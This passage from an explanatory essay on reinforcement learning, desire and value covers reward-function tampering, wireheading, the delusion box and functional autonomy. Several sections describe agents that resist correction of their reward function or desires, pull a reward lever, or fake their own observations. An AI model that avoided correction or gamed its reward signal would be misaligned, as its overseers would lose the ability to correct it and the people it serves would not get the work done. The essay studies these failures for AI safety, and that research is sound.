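so it can raise its score by changing R₂ and R₃. A planner that uses its present reward function scores the same sequence by

R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

and a later change to the reward function adds nothing to the total. At each new step it switches to whatever function it then has.

The robot that scores futures with its present reward function, which counts cups, can foresee that after the reset it will have no reason to deliver them. It therefore avoids the reset, and it would also have a reason to stop anyone else from pulling the lever. This can be a serious drawback if the present function is wrong. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, an agent's reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and a visit to the user would correct it to reward collecting diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later choices avoids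 the user and keeps collecting rocks.

The other version of this planner makes each choice as if it will keep following its present reward function. The robot imagines delivering nine cups after the reset, so its only reason not to pull the lever is that pulling it takes a step. If it took no step, the robot would be indifferent. In the example with rocks, this agent neither seeks nor avoids the user. It happens to pass the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. An agent that maximizes its future reward signal instead changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

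In their proofs, Everitt and colleagues assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices. If people could inspect the robot's reward function and would help the robot only if they liked what they saw, even a planner that judges outcomes by its current reward function might have a reason to change that function.

These planners also need to use their reward function to evaluate states they have only imagined. An engineer can build this in, but an animal probably can't use its own reward function this way, so it has to learn from the rewards it actually receives. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a planner with this limitation.

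### An agent and an editor of its desires

Byrnes divides the learner into an agent that plans and has desires about the things it can think of, and a simple process, which he calls a "demon", that edits those desires. The process compares how much the agent desires a situation with the reward that arrives. If the agent gave a situation 10 points and the reward is −5, the process lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. The process has no model of the world or of what determines reward. It does much the same job as the TD error, except that the values it corrects guide a planner.

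Together the two parts tend towards higher reward, but the agent plans to bring about what it desires. The robot may know that the lever would raise its reward signal and still not want to pull it, because knowing a fact doesn't give the fact any value. In Byrnes's model, only the editing process can systematically attach desires to particular things in the world, and it acts only when reward differs from what the agent expected.

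Suppose the robot now pulls the lever by accident. The reward of 10 is much higher than it expected, so the process raises the value of whatever the robot has in mind, perhaps the lever, the cup it is holding or the signal itself. Because the reset is permanent, the robot gains nothing by pulling again. But every activity now gives a reward of 10, so its preference for delivering cups is likely to fade as other activities gain value. If the lever's effect wore off each evening, the robot could learn to pull it every morning.

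Byrnes thinks such an agent might come to want the reward signal, but gives reasons why it might not. If the process credits mainly what came just before the unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much credit. Blocking would also make the desire less likely to form. For example, a child learns that candy is good long before learning that candy triggers certain signals in the brain. By then candy already predicts the reward, so the signals gain no value. If a desire for the signal does develop, Byrnes expects it will usually be one among others.

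Whether the robot acts like a planner depends on how its learned values extend to situations it has never experienced. If its predictions of reward fully accounted for how the reward function works, they would give the untried lever a score of 90, and the robot would act like a planner that maximizes its future signal. In Byrnes's model, the learning process credits things the agent is already thinking about, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

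The agent may also discover that something is editing its desires. Byrnes argues that by default it will try to stop the editing, because an agent that no longer wants something is less likely to bring it about. The robot with a present reward function guarded the lever for the same reason. But the agent could also come to approve of the editing if the editing had made it want more. Byrnes finds both attitudes in himself. He wouldn't mind if his brain gradually made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children.

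## Functional autonomy: when a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport called a motive *functionally autonomous* if it had grown out of an earlier need but no longer served that need. He thought most adult motives were like this. If he was right, something that once only predicted reward can become worth having for itself. Temporal-difference (TD) learning explains how such a thing gains value, but it is much less clear whether it explains why the value lasts.

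### Mill's miser and Allport's sailor

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people seem to want money or virtue for itself. He said that money is at first worth no more than a pile of shiny stones, except for what it buys. But people associate it so strongly with the things it buys that they come to want the money itself. Some want to have it more than they want to spend it, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their other desires fade. Mill thought that money then became part of their happiness, and that virtue could become part of it in the same way.

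G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts Mill's claim that people desire only pleasure. Mill had defended the claim by saying that the miser enjoys having money, or expects to, and is unhappy without it. But this doesn't settle whether the miser wants the coins or the pleasure of having them. "The rat wants reward" is similarly ambiguous, because "reward" could mean the sugar or the signal.

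Mill also allowed that someone with a settled purpose may keep acting on it out of habit after the pleasure has gone, and may want the goal only because they are used to pursuing it. A miser who hoards out of habit behaves like one who enjoys his coins, but no longer gets pleasure from them.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or bodily needs. His best-known example is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it and, now a rich banker, longs for it more than ever. Another is a workman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when good work costs him money. A third is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the neighbours and the law. She comes to love the child and stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal who lives off her.

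Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full, and others kept taking a long path to food for a time after they had learned a shorter one. Olson put an irritating coating on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the study began, their ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned them far more than untreated rats did. Allport acknowledged that the study didn't show whether the habit was permanent.

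William McDougall had already asked why, if habits can become motives, the most practised habits don't become the strongest motives. People dress every day, for example, without developing a passion for it. Allport answered that a skill supplies its own motive only while it is unfinished. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking, but once they have mastered it they walk to get somewhere. Science, art and love can keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes with them. This explanation suits a musician, but it fits badly with some of Allport's own evidence, such as a rat cleaning its ears, which is a skill the rat has already mastered.

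Peter Bertocci pressed a similar question in 1940. Allport replied that a motive could be independent of its origins but never of the person's present self. This was a large concession, because it means something in the present must keep the motive going. In 1942 David McClelland raised a simpler possibility, that functional autonomy is a matter of extinction. An old motive may be dying out so slowly that it looks permanent, and a month of ear-cleaning is too short to rule this out.

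### Three tests for a motive

Part of the difficulty is that "valued in its own right" can mean at least three things.

- The value survives devaluation. The learner still values the thing after the original reward has lost its appeal, without having met the thing in the meantime.
- The value survives extinction. The learner still values the thing after meeting it many times with no reward.
- The thing counts as a reward in planning. When the learner compares possible futures, having the thing raises a future's score whatever it leads to.

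| | Survives devaluation? | Survives extinction? | Counts as a reward in planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miser's money | Yes, as Mill describes him: he wants it more as his other desires fade | Unknown, because the money would still buy things | Apparently, if he turns down comforts he could easily afford |
| The retired sailor's sea | Yes: he no longer needs the wages | Unknown, because he has been ashore | Unclear: he may want the company or the excitement |
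| The chimpanzee's poker chip | Nobody tested this | Doubtful: chimpanzees learned to tell worthless tokens from good ones | Some evidence against: Moos worked much less when he already had thirty chips |

None of the three clearly survives extinction, which is the hardest test. A convincing case would be a miser who kept treasuring banknotes for years after they became worthless. The rats that worked for the sugar cue after the sugar was spoiled show only that a cue's value can survive devaluation of the reward.

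### Why the value should fade

In the light-tone-food chain, a cue's value survived devaluation but fell once the learner met the cue again without reward. By the same rule, even a miser who never tries to spend his money should lose interest in it. Suppose he counts his coins every evening, and the only result is that he has the same coins the next evening. With no reward and γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9V − V, or −0.1V. If α is 0.5, the coins lose 5% of their value each evening and half of it in two weeks. With γ at 0.99, losing half takes about four and a half months. Mill described a miser who wants his money more as he gets older, and nothing in this calculation could produce that increase.

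Allport knew that a conditioned response dies out unless the original reward sometimes follows. He thought some human motives were exceptions, and pointed out that a single accident or battle can leave someone with a lifelong phobia. But fear is a poor model for love of the sea, because people avoid what they fear and so may never discover that it has become harmless. Someone who loves the sea will go back to it and learn whether it is still rewarding.

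### What might keep the value alive

The value may last because the learner rarely tests it. A sailor who stays ashore has no experience that would lower the sea's value. If he sails once a year and α is 0.05, the value takes about fourteen years to halve. This could explain his longing, but it also implies that he would get over it if he sailed every weekend, and many retired sailors who sail that often presumably still love the sea.

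Occasional reward doesn't preserve much of the value either. If one voyage in ten still brings a reward of 1, the value settles at around 0.1, and it falls towards zero if the reward stops. Animals used to occasional reward often keep responding for longer after it stops than those rewarded every time, but a TD learner with a fixed learning rate doesn't show this, because each unrewarded trial removes the same fraction of the remaining value.

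Where the learner meets the cue may also matter. Rigoli notes that an extinguished Pavlovian response can return when the animal meets the cue in a different chamber, or after time has passed. He says nobody has established that the same is true of things that people and animals work for. If it is, a sailor who had tired of the sea at one harbour might still long for it elsewhere.

In most of Allport's examples, it is more likely that the activity came to bring new rewards. The sailor may have started for the wages and stayed because he enjoyed the company, the skill and the weather. The mother may have begun caring for her child out of fear, but a bond with a child is probably rewarding without any earlier training. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek closeness and cooperation in every culture studied, and that they are curious even when curiosity brings no other benefit.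 Such curiosity could also explain why Allport's student, who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, stays absorbed in the subject for life.

New rewards would also answer McDougall's objection, since getting dressed doesn't usually lead to any. On this explanation, Allport was right that a motive can outlast the need it came from, but the motive still depends on reward. The TD rule needs no change, because the new rewards still confirm the value.

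Learning may also slow with age. Rigoli reports that people largely acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and keep them afterwards. In a TD learner, this would mean α shrinks. If α is 1 on the first encounter, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the value is the average of all outcomes so far. After 100 rewarded encounters, 100 unrewarded ones would halve the value, and 900 would reduce it to a tenth.

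If α shrinks fast enough, the value never disappears. Suppose α is 0.1 on the first unrewarded encounter and halves on each one after that. About 81% of the value then remains, however many unrewarded encounters follow. This is the only one of these changes that lets transferred value survive extinction indefinitely, but a learner like this could hardly correct any of its mistakes, unless learning slowed for some values and not for others. A shrinking α also wouldn't explain interests that people develop late in life. And adults' values may be stable because most people go on living among others who approve of those values.

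### Moving learned value into the reward function

In Rigoli's more direct proposal, a cue first gains cached value through Pavlovian learning, and this value then enters the reward function the animal uses to make decisions. The cue becomes an end, and a planner can work out how to get it just as it would for food. His main evidence is the experiment by Parkinson in which rats learned to press for a cue for sugar that had since been spoiled.

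He rejects as too strict the objection that a reward function can't, by definition, contain cached values. He argues that anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must also accept learned values in it. That is reasonable given his broad use of "reward function". But the rats would have behaved the same way if they had planned as far as the cue and then looked up its cached value, as Daw and colleagues suggest.

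The two accounts differ on what happens when reward stops following the cue. A cached value is a prediction, so it should fall, whereas a cue that had become a reward like sugar would keep its value without further support. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating animals that keep meeting them without the original reward, so his acquired ends may be temporary. An animal can treat a cue as an end while planning and still lose interest in it later.

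Temporary ends could still be useful. Rigoli compares them to subgoals in chess, where nobody can follow every move to the end of the game. Money leads to good things in most circumstances, so a person can avoid much calculation by planning only as far as getting money. He also suggests that people generalize from concrete ends to abstract ones. Someone who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to their parents might conclude that they value tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He describes this idea as speculative.

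Rigoli also argues that people can adopt an end just by seeing others pursue it. In an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs improved the observers' performance on a new task.

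Nobody had paired the discs with any other reward, so Rigoli concludes that the children wanted them for their own sake. But the children may have guessed that the discs were useful, or wanted what the others had. A devaluation test can't settle this, because there is no original reward to devalue. Other evidence for imitation is weaker. In one study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. If people do adopt ends by imitation, that would explain how something can become valuable without the step-by-step transfer that TD learning describes. It is still unclear whether such ends last without further examples to copy.

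### Schroeder's theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to want something for itself is to treat it as a reward, not merely as a predictor of one. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan explains and defends this theory. People who want something usually act to get it and enjoy having it, but Schroeder thinks neither is essential. On his view, wanting depends on the mind responding to the thing with a certain kind of learning signal.

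Tan uses Galen Strawson's imaginary "Weather Watchers", who can't move or act but hope for sunshine and dread storms, to show that action isn't essential. He then describes a study of people addicted to heroin to show that pleasure isn't essential either. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get an injection of morphine, even when the dose was so small that they reported no pleasure from it and rated it worthless. They did not do so for salt water. This is an example of "wanting" without "liking", though it doesn't show whether they wanted the drug for itself or because it had once predicted something better.

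The theory works better if the learning signal is r, the reward term in the TD error, rather than the whole error. Tan leaves open how a mind or machine might produce the signal, and describes dopamine only as the way people and many other animals do. But dopamine neurons also respond to a cue that merely predicts reward. If any burst of dopamine were enough to make something an end, the animal would want every surprising predictor of reward for its own sake.

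We can test this version by permanently stopping the food at the end of the light-tone-food chain. If the tone is only a predictor, its value falls to zero, and then the light's does too. But if reaching the tone brings a reward of 1 by itself, the light's value settles at 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Only a reward can keep its predictors valuable indefinitely. If being at sea has become a reward for the sailor, the harbour and the smell of tar should keep their appeal however often he sails without pay.

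Schroeder's theory therefore clarifies what it means to say that the sailor loves the sea for itself, but it doesn't explain how the sea could change from a means to an end.

### Goals as the source of reward

Juechems and Summerfield reverse the usual order and derive reward from goals. They extend the idea that reward is movement towards the body's ideal state, and suggest that people also learn ideal levels for things like professional status, moral worth or financial security. The reward for an action is

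reward = distance to the goal before − distance to the goal after

Suppose the banker wants to spend forty days a year at sea and has managed ten. A five-day voyage reduces his distance from the goal from 30 days to 25, which gives him a reward of 5 even though nobody pays him. His love of the sea survives without wages because reaching the goal is itself the reward.

This fits much of what people do, such as climbing mountains or finishing puzzles. It fits the miser less well, because getting richer often doesn't reduce the desire for money. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the problem, but cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days. They also accept that people sometimes do things just because they enjoy them, such as eating more dessert when already full.

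It is harder to explain where the goals come from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner chooses goals for the reward they are likely to bring. Juechems and Summerfield admit that this explanation is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that some goals start as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but say they don't know how people set goals.

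De Font-Reaulx turns this into an objection. Acquiring a new goal looks like learning, and learning requires an aim. But goals were supposed to supply that aim, so each new goal seems to need an earlier one to explain it.

The regress can stop if the earliest goals are inborn and the process that adds new ones isn't itself guided by a goal. TD learning is such a process, since it adjusts values without representing what they are for, and imitation might be another. This answers the logical objection but brings back the practical one, that a goal learned through TD should fade when reward stops unless something else maintains it.

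De Font-Reaulx would drop the distinction between means and ends. In his view, every want is an estimate of basic value, and reward signals are only one kind of evidence about it. Reflection can also change the estimate, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. On this view, the sailor's wages were early evidence that the sea was worth something, and he kept the estimate after the wages stopped. This account avoids reducing love or science to a way of getting innate reward signals, but it doesn't explain why years of unpaid sailing wouldn't count as evidence against the sea.

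### Reading other people's means as ends

An observer can make the opposite mistake, treating something as an end when a person values it only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

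Standard methods for learning a person's goals tend to mistake means for ends. They show people pairs of short sequences of events, ask which they prefer, and look for a reward function that explains the answers. The methods assume that people judge only the rewards within each sequence, but people also consider where each sequence leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every sequence is a single step from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the person's value function, apart from a constant. Longer sequences give a mixture of reward and value.

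They define the mixture, ignoring changes of scale, as

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β (beta) is the share of value that has leaked in. Value here has no discount. It measures how much more reward than average lies ahead.

A small β can do a lot of damage. Their example has three states, which could be ordinary days, packing for a holiday and the holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and the holiday 20. The chance to start packing comes up about once in 100 days, the holiday lasts a day, and then ordinary life resumes. The agent can also keep packing and never leave.

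With these numbers, the value of a day of packing is about 18.6 higher than that of an ordinary day, because the holiday comes next. If β is 0.1, the learned reward for packing is higher than for an ordinary day by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96.

| Policy | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pack, go on holiday, wait for the next chance | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Keep packing forever | −1 | 0.96 |

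An assistant that maximizes the learned reward will pack forever, which is the worst it could do for the person it is trying to help. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β, however small, leads to this result if the holiday is good enough and chances to take one are rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the steps leading to them are easy to repeat. They acknowledge that a reward function learned in practice is unlikely to match their formula exactly.

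The bonuses that Ng and colleagues proved safe are also based on the value of states, but a learner gains nothing by staying in a valuable state and loses the bonus if it leaves without reaching something better. The assistant, by contrast, collects the state's value again every day it stays. A miser whose money has become a reward is in a similar position, except that he made the change himself and may not consider it a mistake.

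When means can become ends, it is harder for an observer to infer what someone wants from what they do. If Mill was right about misers, one person could save money to buy a house while another saves because he wants the money itself. An assistant that assumed everyone who saves wants to buy something could spend the miser's savings on a house, which would make him unhappy because he wanted to keep the money.

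## Whether value attaches to the world or to the learner's representation of it

If a thief secretly replaced a miser's coins with perfect fakes, the miser would go on counting them as happily as before. This doesn't show that he valued only the look and feel of coins, since he would still believe they were real. Similarly, a rat that works for a light may want the light itself or only the experience of seeing it.

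A TD learner computes V(s) from s, its internal description of the situation, called the *state representation*. In a program this might be a list of numbers from a camera, and in a rat it is presumably a pattern of brain activity. A learner has nothing else to compute value from, so in one sense value always attaches to representations.

But this only shows where the learner stores the value. A price list puts prices next to words, yet customers pay for bread, not for the word "bread". Likewise, a learner can store a number with an internal description of a light. What the learner values depends on what the description is about.

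### What would make a value about a button

Suppose a robot gets a reward when someone presses a red button on the wall, and comes to value the press. The robot's representation of the press might refer to the button itself or only to a red disc in the camera image.

One test is whether the description stays the same when the view changes. As the robot moves past, the disc in its view grows, shifts and narrows into an ellipse. If the robot's description stays constant during this but changes when someone removes the button, it tracks the button rather than any particular image.

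Another test is whether errors correct the value. If the robot values a picture of a press and no reward follows, the TD error lowers the value of the picture's features. Over time, value comes to depend on what brings reward rather than on what resembles it. But errors can correct only mistakes that change the reward signal. If a picture can fool the reward sensor, the picture brings reward too, and no error lowers its value.

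Some philosophers also hold that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it is wrong. The appetite of the sodium-depleted rats that drank lithium chloride presumably evolved because salty things usually contained sodium. By this test, the rats mistook lithium chloride for the sodium they needed, rather than valuing only its salty taste.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, applies this kind of argument to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of feelings. According to one theory, a pleasant feeling is an instruction to get more of that experience. If so, and if such feelings drive all decisions, people only pursue experiences. Carruthers argues instead that a pleasant feeling represents something as good for the animal, because that information makes such feelings useful for choosing and learning. He also points out that people can't help looking at a gruesome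 accident, whereas an instruction to have less of the unpleasant experience should make them look away.

The accident example is weaker than the argument from function, since curiosity might make people look despite such an instruction. The argument from function, however, implies that the robot's V is about future reward, because its engineers built the value function to predict the reward number. Carruthers could reply that in animals the reward signal itself evolved to indicate what is good for them.

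We can reduce the difficulty by separating the number from the description it belongs to. When the robot assigns a value of 0.9 to pressing the button, the description represents the press and the number represents how much reward to expect. The robot can therefore value the button even though the number estimates reward, much as an estate agent's valuation is about a house even though the figure is in pounds.

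### A button and a video of it

Suppose the robot represents what it sees with three features: the image of a button being pressed, visual depth, and the edge of a screen. A real press has the image and depth and brings a reward of 1, while a video of a press has the image and the screen edge and brings 0. The robot predicts the reward by adding up the values of the features present, then updates those values with the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

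Let α be 0.1 and let all values start at zero. The first real press gives an error of 1, so the values of image and depth each rise to 0.1. The robot then sees a video, predicts 0.1 and gets no reward. The error is −0.1, so the value of image falls to 0.09 and that of screen to −0.01.

We can work out where the values settle without following every step. A real press always changes image and depth by the same amount, and a video always changes image and screen by the same amount. The value of image therefore always equals depth plus screen, as it does here: 0.09 = 0.1 − 0.01. Learning stops when both predictions are correct:

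image + depth = 1

image + screen = 0

Adding these gives 2 × image + depth + screen = 1. Since depth + screen equals image, 3 × image = 1. Image settles at 1/3, depth at 2/3 and screen at −1/3.

| What the robot sees | Features present | Value it assigns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real press | Image, depth | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1 |
| A video on a visible screen | Image, screen | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 | 0 |
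| A video with no screen edge in view | Image | 1/3 | 0 |

The image of a press keeps a third of the value, even though the robot tells real presses from videos perfectly in training and appears to value only real ones. The screen's negative value offset the image's value in every training video, so there was no prediction error to correct. The robot therefore assigns a value of 1/3 to a new kind of video with no screen edge in view.

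If the robot often sees such videos, its prediction errors will push the value of the image feature down to 0, and further real presses will bring the value of depth up to 1. But a headset that shows the press in depth produces both features of a real press, so the robot will give that sight the full value of 1. If half of all such sights come from the headset and bring no reward, their value will hover around 0.5, because the robot represents headset presses and real ones identically. To tell them apart, it would need another feature, such as whether it can touch the button.

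So training teaches a learner to reject the counterfeits it has met, as long as its state representation includes something that sets them apart. The learner may still accept new ones. Training alone also can't separate things that always occur together, such as the button's movement and the current in the wire behind it.

Being fooled by an image doesn't show that a learner values the image itself. The miser counts his fake coins because he thinks they are real. A better test is whether the learner's value for the image changes when it learns that the image isn't the real thing. If the robot sees the edge of the screen, its value for the video drops from 1/3 to 0 at once, without any new reward or disappointment. A learner that valued only the image would have no reason to value it less after seeing the edge.

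### Values for states that an animal can only infer

The robot's features were all things it could see, but animals also seem to attach values to states they have to infer. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* gives the example of people who wake up on a Saturday. They see the same bedroom as on Friday, but they don't have to relearn the value of going to work. They know they are in a different state, and they already have values for it.

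Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, tested whether dopamine responses depend on such inferences. In one task a reward always followed a cue, while in another it followed on 90% of trials. If the wait varies but the reward always comes, a mouse that has waited a long time can be nearly certain that the reward is about to arrive. If the reward sometimes fails to come, a long wait also suggests that there will be none on this trial. For example, if 2 out of 100 trials bring the reward at the last possible moment and 10 bring none, a mouse still waiting at that moment should expect the reward with a probability of only 2 in 12, or about 17%. The dopamine responses differed between the two tasks in a way that fitted a TD learner that estimates which hidden state it is in.

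Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018, *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*) trained 11 mice with a single odour that came before 1 microlitre of sugar water in some blocks of five trials and before 10 microlitres in others. After training, the researchers occasionally gave a block of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres instead.

A learner with a single state for the odour would expect about the average reward, 5.5 microlitres, so its prediction error would be −3.5 for a 2-microlitre drop and +2.5 for an 8-microlitre drop. A learner that distinguishes small blocks from big ones should react differently once the first trial of a block has shown it the amount. If it takes a block of 2-microlitre drops for a small block, it expects 1 microlitre on the next trial and has an error of +1. If it takes a block of 8-microlitre drops for a big block, it expects 10 microlitres and has an error of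 −2.

On the first trial of a block, dopamine rose steadily with the amount of reward. On the second trial, it no longer did, and the model with two inferred states fitted the responses better than the model with one. The mice's anticipatory licking changed in the same way. After the second trial, they licked more for the smaller new amounts and less for the larger ones.

The value therefore can't belong to the smell alone. The mice may have only remembered the last drop and treated "this odour after a small drop" as a separate state, but even that state includes more than the current smell. A more serious limitation is that the two hidden states differed only in the amount of reward, so the experiment can't show that mice value an object in the world.

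Choice tasks give similar results. In one, mice choose between two options, and the better option occasionally changes without warning. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* explains how this task can distinguish two kinds of learner. A simple caching learner changes an option's value only after choosing it, whereas a learner that infers which option is currently better also lowers the value of the left option when the right one is rewarded. The mice's dopamine release depended on past results from both options, as expected if they were inferring which option was better. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* compared many models of a similar task, and those that updated beliefs about the hidden state best matched both the choices and the dopamine release.

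Dopamine can reflect inferred value even when the animal shows no desire for the cue. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to cues that had never been followed by reward but whose value the rats could infer. The noise in Sharpe's experiment was a cue of this kind, and her rats would not press a lever to hear it.

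In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex holds the brain's description of the current state, especially the parts the animal can't see. This could explain why Burke's rats with damage there would not work for a cue that predicted only a change of flavour. Without a detailed description, two equally good flavours might count as the same state. But according to research Carruthers cites, this area instead represents how good outcomes are. Other areas also help infer the state, including the hippocampus and, as Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) found, the medial prefrontal cortex.

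### How the division into states affects what a learner can value

A learner can't give different values to two situations it describes the same way. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) goes further and argues that dividing up situations is itself part of valuing.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether people mix meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?". Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something of her former life, because her old values survive in how she divides up her options.

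Aronowitz thinks we could dismiss the question as a leftover from what Masha used to value if she were a machine whose designers had chosen her states to suit her rewards, because the states would then add no information beyond the rewards. But the ways people divide experience into states have other sources. For instance, French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changes direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there.

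The language example shows that divisions don't simply follow from present rewards, but it suggests that many have little to do with caring about anything. Masha's question affects what she eats, but whether this counts as valuing seems partly a matter of definition, since she would presumably be happy to drop the question if someone pointed it out. The robot example needs only a more modest claim. If the robot's description leaves out depth and screens, a real press and a video are the same state to it, and no amount of reward can make it prefer one to the other.

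### A box that falsifies observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine an agent that can make its own counterfeits, rather than receiving them from outside as in the earlier examples. Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which it can program to replace its observations with any others. They consider four idealised planners, each of which learns that the box exists.

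| Agent | What it tries to maximize | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward number it receives | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

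The reward seeker can use the delusion box to falsify only its reward and leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau show that if it would otherwise get an average reward of 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau define the goal seeker's goal by observations alone, which makes its behaviour more surprising, because a goal sounds like something in the world. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes one, faking them is worth 2⁹, or 512, times as much. The agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance that the box is there is only slightly above 1 in 512. The knowledge seeker mostly avoids the box because observations it has written itself teach it little about the world outside.

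Ring and Orseau conclude that the first three agents have no inherent interest in their environment. This is true of the agents they define because those agents are scored on what they receive, but it doesn't show that every agent with a goal would use the box. These agents are also not much like a TD learner that caches values, which would have no cached value for the box until it had tried it.

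*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an alternative, credited to Bill Hibbard, in which an agent scores the state of the world as the agent represents it. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. Honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The program could instead alter its sensor to report a win while it loses the game. An agent that scores its reward and an agent that scores the board would both know that the sensor will report a win, but the first gives this plan 1 and the second gives it −1.

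An agent of the second kind still computes everything from an internal description. But it evaluates a plan to alter its sensor by its present standard, just as the robot judged the lever by its present reward function, and it knows that the altered sensor will be wrong. Everitt and Hutter compare altering the sensor to checking a fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Someone who wants milk gains nothing from this, because they know they are seeing only a picture.

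Assigning value to states in an agent's model of the world protects the agent from deliberately fooling itself, but not from being mistaken. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. Its values were about its hair, but its model of the world was wrong. The designers also have to write the function that scores the states, which is difficult if they can't tell what the agent's internal descriptions stand for.

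### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that it is similarly difficult to say what people value. People care mostly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light reaching their eyes. Statisticians call these *latent variables*. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

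Wentworth points to a tension in wanting a friend to be happy. People want the friend to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. But "happy" and "friend" are parts of a person's model of the world, and nothing guarantees that those parts correspond to anything outside the model. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist.

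He raises the problem because an AI trying to help someone get what they want would face it. If the AI relied on the person's own model, it would inherit their mistakes. If it used a better model, some of the things they care about might not appear in it. Learning from the person's judgements is also risky. If people were asked to rank pictures of possible worlds, they would give low ranks to those with news reports of mass graves, and the AI might conclude that they want killings kept out of the news.

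The ghost example shows that a desire can be about something beyond the learner's experience even if that thing doesn't exist. So even when nothing in the world matches a learner's representation, we can't conclude that the learner values only the representation. Most cases are easier than the ghost example. For example, Wentworth notes that trees form a pattern that even a very different mind could recognise, since examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. The light before the sugar is also such a pattern, so it is reasonable to say that the rat's description of the light is about the light.

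### Would people leave a simulated life?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Most people say they would refuse, and many philosophers have taken this to show that people care about more than their experiences. Everitt and Hutter remark that an agent maximizing reward would plug in, whereas one that valued the state of the world would not.

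In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, their answers depended on what they were told real life would be like.

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who chose to leave |
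|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard reasons that more people would have chosen to leave Nozick's machine if contact with reality mattered greatly to them. He proposes that people prefer whatever life they already have, and that this also explains why they refuse to enter the machine. In his view, the refusal is therefore no evidence that they value reality.

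These percentages are rough because each group had only 24 students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports 13% as the result of the reversed question, but that figure comes only from the prison version, where staying is obviously attractive. In the version without details, about half the students would have given up everything they knew for an unknown life because it was real.

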